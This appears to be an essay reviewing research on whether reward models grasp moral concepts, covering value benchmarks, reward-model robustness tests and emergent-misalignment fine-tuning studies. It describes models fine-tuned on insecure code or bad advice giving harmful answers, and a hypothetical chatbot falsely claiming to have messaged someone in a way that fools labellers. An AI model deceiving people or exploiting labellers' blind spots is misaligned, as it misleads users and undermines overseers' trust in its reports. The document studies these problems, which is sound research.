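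Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that the benchmark underestimates what models can do. They gave models the philosophers' task of writing the criteria. For 100 dilemmas, the lists by three leading models covered 83.6 to 89.0 per cent of the philosophers' lists, whereas the same models' ordinary answers had scored about 70 per cent. They also found that 44 per cent of the philosophers' criteria were too specific by the benchmark's own rules. After they had language models rewrite those criteria, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

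This is good evidence that models know which considerations matter, but weaker evidence that they use them. A model with only 3 billion parameters wrote lists that covered 81.2 per cent of the philosophers' content, though its own answers scored only 54.4. Either moral knowledge is easy to acquire from text, or a long list of general considerations will cover most of what any philosopher would write. More general criteria are also easier to meet, so we should expect part of the increase after rewriting. The facsimile problem also remains, because a model that had only absorbed the vocabulary of ethics textbooks might list considerations well. Zhu and Lazar accept that their results don't settle whether models reach their judgements for the right reasons.

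### A single score and the model that produces it

These studies tested language models that write out their reasoning, whereas a standard reward model produces only a number. A kind but vague answer and an accurate but cold one might both score 1.2, so the score doesn't show which qualities produced it. The scoring layer can't state a reason or draw an inference, so there is no more reason to credit it, on its own, with the concept of kindness than to credit the sniffer dog with the concept of an explosive.

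But the language model that a reward model is built on may represent kindness and accuracy separately. If the reward model lowers an answer's score because it represents the answer as humiliating, it may be scoring the answer for the right reason without being able to state that reason, like the nurse who can't explain what was cruel about the remark.

In the research on colour, the classifier that told warm colours from cool ones worked in much the same way as a scoring layer, but it did best when it read an early layer, while scoring layers usually read the final one. A language model could therefore compute something relevant to kindness that has little effect on the score. Training a reward model usually changes the layers underneath as well, which might make the score depend on this information or might remove the information.

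Generative reward models don't solve the problem, because their written reasons can be faulty even when the verdict is right, as in the French Revolution example. Changing one relevant fact in an answer and checking whether the score changes gives better evidence of what the score depends on.

### Whether grasp matters if the verdicts are right

One could object that none of this matters to developers. If a model gave the right verdict in every possible case, including every case where someone changes a single detail, it would have the concept's intension. A better grasp of cruelty could not improve its scoring of answers, so whether it really understood the concept would be a question for philosophers.

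The objection is correct about such a model, but nobody could know they had one, because no test covers every possible case. If a model makes no mistakes on 3,000 randomly chosen cases, developers can be about 95 per cent confident that its error rate on cases of the same kind is below 1 in 1,000. They learn much less about cases of a different kind, which reward models regularly have to score when they are used to train another model.

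Suppose two models rank patients for organ transplants, and both agree with a panel of doctors on all 3,000 test cases. One ranks patients by medical need and their chance of benefiting. The other has learned to predict the panel from patterns in its past decisions. Then a patient offers to pay for a new hospital wing in return for a place at the top of the list, which nobody did in the test cases. We have reason to expect the first model to ignore the offer, because it changes neither the patient's need nor their chance of benefiting. The second might ignore it too, but its agreement with the panel on the test cases gives us little reason to expect this. Haas and colleagues similarly say that moral competence is likely to be "the best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale".

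Developers can only learn about a model's reasons by running more tests or examining its internal state, so their evidence will always be incomplete. But some tests reveal more than others. Developers would learn more about the hospital wing by offering the panel's patients money, one at a time, than by running another 3,000 ordinary cases. Similarly, someone deciding whether to trust a new doctor will usually learn more by asking why she recommends an operation than by counting how often she has agreed with her colleagues.

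For a reward model, being moved by its judgements matters much less than judging for the right reasons. Its job is to score answers, and the developers' training procedure determines what effect the scores have. An amoralist who recognised cruelty for the right reasons could do that job well, as long as he reported his judgements honestly. Being moved would matter more in the model trained on those scores, because that model has to act.

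## What four kinds of learner would do on new cases, and what tests have found

Suppose developers train a reward model to pick the kinder of two replies to someone who is upset. In every training pair, the kinder reply also has the warmer tone, and the labellers know the facts and choose correctly. At least four kinds of learner would fit these pairs equally well:

- A *surface learner* picks the reply with the warmer tone.
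- A *labeller predictor* picks the reply it expects the labellers to choose, which makes it a kind of human simulator.
- A *boundary matcher* picks the reply that people today would call kinder if they knew the facts. It draws the boundary of "kind" exactly where informed people now draw it, including any mistakes they make.
- A *concept learner* picks a reply because of what makes it kinder, and revises its verdict when it meets a good reason to.

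The four kinds of learner would disagree about some cases unlike the training pairs. For example, a woman whose father has died asks a chatbot how to register the death. One reply is full of endearments but hints that she should have visited him more often, while the other is brisk and tells her which office to go to. Later she asks the chatbot to tell her brother about the death. In one reply, the chatbot falsely says it has told him, which the labellers can't check. In the other, it admits that it can't send messages.

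The other two cases involve changes in what people think. In one, people get used to mocking the bereaved and come to approve of it, without learning anything new. In the other, almost everyone thinks it kind to hide a terminal diagnosis from a patient, as many doctors did in the mid-twentieth century. Then someone points out that the patient loses the chance to say goodbye.

| New case | Surface learner | Labeller predictor | Boundary matcher | Concept learner |
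|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm but hurtful reply, or brisk but kind one | Warm reply | Brisk reply | Brisk reply | Brisk reply |
| False claim that fools labellers, or honest admission | Whichever is warmer | False claim | Honest admission | Honest admission |
| People come to approve of mocking the bereaved | Whichever is warmer | Mockery, once it has data on the change | Sympathy | Sympathy |
| A good argument against hiding a diagnosis | Whichever is warmer | Telling the patient, if it expects the argument to persuade labellers | Hiding the diagnosis | Telling the patient |

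The third row assumes that mockery doesn't become kind when people start to like it. On the flexible reading, it might become kind, and the concept learner's scores would then change too. A labeller predictor frozen before the change would still score sympathy higher.

In the first case, only the surface learner would respond differently from the others. The boundary matcher and the concept learner would differ only in the last case. The labeller predictor may agree with the concept learner there, since good arguments sometimes persuade labellers. None of the four cases can distinguish a concept learner from a model that perfectly predicts what well-informed people would say after hearing every good argument, and perhaps no case can if kindness is response-dependent.

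### Predicting a user's choices from examples

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests the first kind of case on language models. It gives a model a list of choices that an imaginary user made between AI assistants. In one example, the user always picks a legal assistant that avoids harm and sends frequent updates over one that corrects its past errors and sends few updates. Either the value or the frequency of updates could explain these choices. The model then has to predict whether the user would prefer an assistant that avoids harm but sends few updates or one that corrects its past errors and sends many.

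The benchmark uses eleven values. Six, such as justice and honesty, are duties from the philosopher W. D. Ross, and five, such as tradition and security, come from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. The researchers used GPT-4o to generate pairs of opposite surface features, such as formal and informal address, and kept the 20 pairs that crowd workers rated most shallow, neutral and widely applicable.

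The researchers tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta on 400 combinations of two values, two surface features and a setting such as healthcare or finance. For each combination, they showed the models 5, 20 or 40 examples and asked ten test questions for each number of examples, which makes 12,000 questions. A model that always went by the value would score 1, one that always went by the surface feature would score 0, and guessing would give 0.5.

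| Condition | Share of choices that followed the value |
|---|---|
| All nine models | 0.30 |
| Lowest model, GPT-4.1 mini | 0.23 |
| Highest model, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.40 |
| Fewest examples | 0.31 |
| 20 examples | 0.30 |
| 40 examples | 0.30 |
| Told to go by the user's underlying values | 0.33 |
| Told to think step by step | 0.25 |

Every model scored below 0.5. The smaller model scored higher in three of five comparisons with a larger model from the same family, and the average gap was only 0.07. Step-by-step reasoning lowered scores, apparently because the models' written reasons were often about the surface features. Scores varied more with the value at stake. When the user favoured tradition, the models followed the value 51 per cent of the time, and they did worst with honesty and self-improvement.

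### Whether 0.30 is a bad score

The examples support both explanations equally, so choosing by the surface feature isn't clearly a mistake. Someone who has picked the assistant with frequent updates forty times may simply like frequent updates. Both options also express a value, so choosing by the value requires assuming that this user cares more about avoiding harm than about correcting errors, although most people care about both.

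More examples of the same kind can't show which explanation is right, because both explanations predict all of them. This may be why the models did no better with 40 examples than with a few.

The scoring can also exaggerate small differences in what models expect of people. If a model estimates that 55 per cent of such users care mainly about the updates, its best guess is the surface feature every time, and it scores 0. If its estimate is 45 per cent, its best guess is always the value, and it scores 1. A score of 0.30 therefore reflects what the models assume people want, but it isn't an error rate. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that predicting the choice that fits the value isn't always reasonable, and suggest that differences between models may be more useful than the raw scores.

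The result with explicit instructions is harder to dismiss, since the models were clearly told to go by underlying values and still scored only 0.33. But the instructions didn't say which value the user held. When the researchers named the value, models picked the matching option 95 per cent of the time, and people 91 per cent. So the models could recognise a named value in a description, but they seldom worked out from the user's choices which value to look for.

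That comparison is not a human baseline for the main task, because nobody asked people to predict choices from the examples alone. People might also rely on the updates. The nine models date from 2024 and 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to how the leading models of late 2026 would score.

The benchmark also involves no training. The models read the examples in a prompt, whereas a reward model's parameters change over many thousands of comparisons from many people. In such data, accidental links between value and style are rarely perfect, and the exceptions provide most of the information. If the value and the style each correctly predict nine choices in ten, and a user gives up frequent updates three times to avoid harm, each of those choices multiplies the odds in favour of the value by 9, for a total of 729. Testing models on a few such exceptions would tell us more about whether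 they can learn a value than adding more ambiguous examples.

### Rewording answers for trained reward models

Some tests of trained reward models avoid this ambiguity by using questions that have a right answer. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) took pairs of answers from RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, and altered them in 28 ways that should not change which answer is better. The alterations included paraphrases, typing errors and extra spaces around punctuation. It tested ten reward models, seven that output a score and three that generate a verdict.

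RewardBench's mathematics questions contained an accidental pattern much like the one in the Deep Value Benchmark. Every correct solution put its final result in a box, and every incorrect one put it under a heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, accuracy fell from above 95 per cent to as low as 73 per cent. Accuracy would have fallen to nearly 0 for a model that judged only by format, and stayed above 95 per cent for one that judged only by correctness. The reward models seem to have used both, usually giving more weight to correctness.

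Accuracy also fell with more natural changes such as paraphrases and typing errors. Under some of the more adversarial changes, it dropped below the 50 per cent expected from chance. The scoring model with the highest accuracy on the original pairs no longer ranked first under 18 of the 28 changes.

Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model with a penalty for giving an answer and its paraphrase different scores. Altering a set of difficult conversations lowered the ordinary model's accuracy by 16.6 percentage points, but the new model's by only 8.7. The penalty also helped with alterations that were nothing like paraphrases. However, it reduced accuracy on the unaltered conversations from 70.6 to 66.4 per cent.

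This method can make a reward model rely less on wording without anyone having to list the wordings that might mislead it. It doesn't correct mistakes that remain when an answer is reworded. A paraphrase of a flattering answer is usually still flattering, and a false claim that labellers believed is still false when paraphrased. A labeller predictor could pass all these tests, because labellers would usually give the same verdict on a paraphrase.

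### When a user's values conflict with their preferred style

*EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reward models can follow a particular user's values. It used 288 user profiles, built from style preferences and answers to the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's beliefs. One user might be religious and like short, warm replies, for example. The test also used 165,888 generated pairs of replies that differed in the values they expressed, in their style, or in both. Four general language models and two trained reward models had to pick the reply that suited the user.

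Giving the best judge a full profile of the user raised its accuracy from 42 to about 75 per cent. The profile contained some 200 statements about values, most of them irrelevant to the question. With only the relevant statements, accuracy passed 99 per cent. That figure was bound to be high, because the test included only conversations on which GPT-4.1 chose perfectly when given the relevant statements. Still, the gap suggests that judges have trouble finding the relevant values in a long profile.

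In some pairs, one reply fitted the user's values and the other fitted the user's preferred style. When the instructions didn't say which mattered more, the judges favoured style by about 33 percentage points on average. One of the trained reward models had the largest gap, at 46.6 points. The judges still favoured style when the researchers cut the profile to four statements about values and four about style, so the length of the value list doesn't explain the result.

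It is again unclear whether the judges were wrong. A religious user who asks for short replies may be happy to read a short secular one, and a judge that always picked the reply closest to the user's own opinions would be rewarding something like sycophancy. The result mainly shows how these judges choose when they have to guess which of a person's stated preferences matters more. The test also measures how well a model follows a description of someone's values, which doesn't require any view about what is good.

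### Why reward models disagree with one another

Tests like these check for surface features that researchers already suspect. Another approach is to look for mistakes where reward models disagree. In *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026) collected answers from various language models to 1,000 prompts and had ten reward models score them. For each of the 45 pairings of reward models, they picked the ten pairs of answers on which the two models' preferences differed most. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged which answer was better in each of these 450 pairs.

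The most successful reward model agreed with the judge in 91.6 per cent of its disputes and the least successful in 24.9 per cent. When two models prefer different answers, the judge can agree with only one of them, so the average over all ten is almost exactly 50 per cent. The cases are also the most extreme disagreements that the researchers could find, so the lowest score doesn't mean that the model is usually wrong. Ranking the models by their disputes gives a different order from ranking them by a standard benchmark. The model that came last here had done much better on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the test.

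Claude Sonnet 4 may have surface preferences of its own, and a reward model that shared them would have won more disputes. Luo and colleagues therefore have stronger evidence that the models had learned different rules than they have about which rule was best.

Reward models disagree partly because they start from different language models. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, compared ten reward models built on either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They used 54 versions of the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", half of them about the worst thing, and recorded the score each model gave to every word or word fragment in its vocabulary.

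Models built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", while models built on Gemma did so for words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". In earlier work, a Gemma model ranked versions of "Love" highest and a Llama model ranked "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

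To find out how long such differences last, Christian and colleagues trained reward models on a small Gemma and a small Llama, using the same data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. Bringing the two models close together took around 100,000 comparisons from another dataset. A third family, Qwen, still differed from both after that much training. Two models that other developers had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons also still differed clearly, though their training method was meant to preserve abilities of the original language model and may have preserved its leanings too.

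One-word answers are a narrow test, and neither "Love" nor "Freedom" is a mistake. But the experiment shows that, in trained reward models, the answer comes largely from the underlying language model when the comparisons don't settle the question. The Deep Value Benchmark could only suggest this. Two developers could therefore train on the same labels and end up with reward models that favor different values.

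### Whether models have a general representation of bad behaviour

If the underlying language model matters this much, it would help to know whether that model already has something like a general concept of good and bad. Some researchers have looked for evidence in *emergent misalignment*, which Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. They trained a well-behaved language model further on code with security flaws. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model could then give harmful answers to unrelated remarks such as "I am bored". Later researchers got similar results by training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about extreme sports.

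Insecure code and cruel advice have little in common that can be described without value terms such as "bad". So when training a model on one also makes it produce the other, a natural explanation is that the model already represents both as bad, and that training pushes it towards bad behaviour in general. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier evidence that models learn to misbehave broadly more easily than in one area only. They also tried to produce a narrowly bad model by varying the training schedule, but didn't succeed.

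Researchers have also studied the models' internal activity. They often describe a feature as a direction in this activity, which they can strengthen or weaken while the model writes. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training a large Llama model on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 per cent. The researchers then strengthened a direction for honesty that they had found in the model before this training, and the rate fell to 24.2 or 20.8 per cent, depending on the method.

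This suggests that the bad training left the model's representation of honesty in place, and that dishonesty explains only part of the misalignment. The steered model scored higher on an honesty test than the original model had, yet about half of the misaligned answers remained. If a single direction from bad to good controlled both honesty and misalignment, restoring honesty should have removed most of those answers.

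In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue more directly against a single direction. They trained several models on the harmful datasets and tested them on 822 prompts. The more similar a prompt was to the training data in the original model's representations, the more the trained model misbehaved. The correlation between a prompt's distance from the training data and the harmfulness of the answers averaged −0.73, compared with −0.07 before the training. Distance would probably predict single answers less well, because the researchers averaged prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported the layer of the network that gave the best result.

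They also compared the directions that different datasets produced. In one model, the direction from bad medical advice had a similarity of 0.77 to the one from risky financial advice and −0.04 to the one from insecure code, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Removing a model's own "bad medical advice" direction cut its misaligned answers from 4.5 to 1.3 per cent, while removing the insecure-code direction from the same model raised them to 15.3 per cent.

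The format of the training data also made a large difference. When Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code, and code as advice, while keeping the content the same, misalignment fell by about half on average. The change in format should have had less effect on a model that had simply learned "be bad" from the content.

Zhang and colleagues trained models on answers to chemistry questions from a public website. Models trained on the most downvoted answers became more misaligned, but even those trained on the most popular answers became somewhat misaligned. Part of the effect may therefore come from narrow training itself, which may weaken a model's earlier safety training whether or not the new data are bad.

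Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained a single model alternately on good and bad financial advice. At first, about 40 good examples seemed to reverse the misalignment and make the model harder to misalign again. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. Once the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and bad advice could misalign the model again. Surface features can evidently mislead researchers who study what models learn about good and bad, as well as the models themselves.

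In *RM-OPD*, Su, Pan and colleagues (2026) found similar evidence about judging. They trained a small generative reward model on one subject after another. Its accuracy in judging the safety of answers fell from 71.9 to 68.9 per cent after training on mathematics, and to 68.0 after training on code. It rose, to 82.2, only after the model was trained on safety. If the model had judged everything by one general idea of a good answer, training in one subject might have helped with the others. This is weak evidence, though, because checking a proof and recognising a dangerous request require different knowledge.

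These results suggest that language models represent something that several kinds of bad advice have in common, but they don't support the claim that a single representation of badness also covers insecure code. Finding one that did wouldn't show which of the four learners a model resembles, because a labeller predictor and a boundary matcher both need some way to represent what people call bad.

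### Which predictions researchers have tested

The table below shows how far these studies and the earlier ones on sycophancy have tested each learner's predicted behaviour. "Untested" means only that none of these studies tested that behaviour.

| New case | Surface learner | Labeller predictor | Boundary matcher | Concept learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface feature and value come apart | Tested | Partly tested | Partly tested | Partly tested |
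| Labellers are misled | Partly tested | Partly tested | Partly tested | Partly tested |
| People's responses change | Untested | Partly tested | Untested | Untested |
| A good argument overturns a common verdict | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |

The rewording tests in the first row can catch a reward model that relies on a surface feature. A model that passes them could still be any of the other three learners, so those cells are only partly tested. The disputes that Luo and colleagues collected don't fit in any one row, because nobody separated the reasons for the disagreements.

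The evidence for the second row comes mostly from the test of Claude 2's reward model on common misconceptions, which didn't fully separate persuasiveness from detail. Researchers could fairly easily run a cleaner test by writing pairs of equally warm and detailed replies in which one reply makes a false claim, and showing them to labellers who can't check the claim. They could then see whether a reward model with access to the truth repeats the labellers' mistake.

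For cases where people's responses change, EVALUESTEER shows that judges can change their verdicts when told that a user has different values. But it compares different people, not the same people before and after a change, and it tells the judge to serve the user. A closer test would describe a society that had come to approve of mocking the bereaved, then ask which reply people there would call kinder and which reply is kinder. A labeller predictor that treated those people as its labellers would give the same answer to both questions. A boundary matcher or a concept learner would give different answers, unless the flexible reading is right.

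The last row would be the most informative, because only it separates the boundary matcher from the concept learner. Researchers could collect good and bad arguments against a common verdict, matched so that both kinds persuade the same share of labellers. A labeller predictor would change its verdict equally often for both kinds, a boundary matcher would change it for neither, and a concept learner would change it only for the good ones. The arguments would have to be new because of the facsimile problem.

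Deciding which arguments are good requires some moral views, as choosing labellers does. Researchers could begin with bad arguments that contain a plain error of fact or logic, such as the false claim that patients who learn their diagnosis always die sooner. People who disagree about whether to tell a patient the diagnosis can still agree that this false claim is no reason to change their minds.
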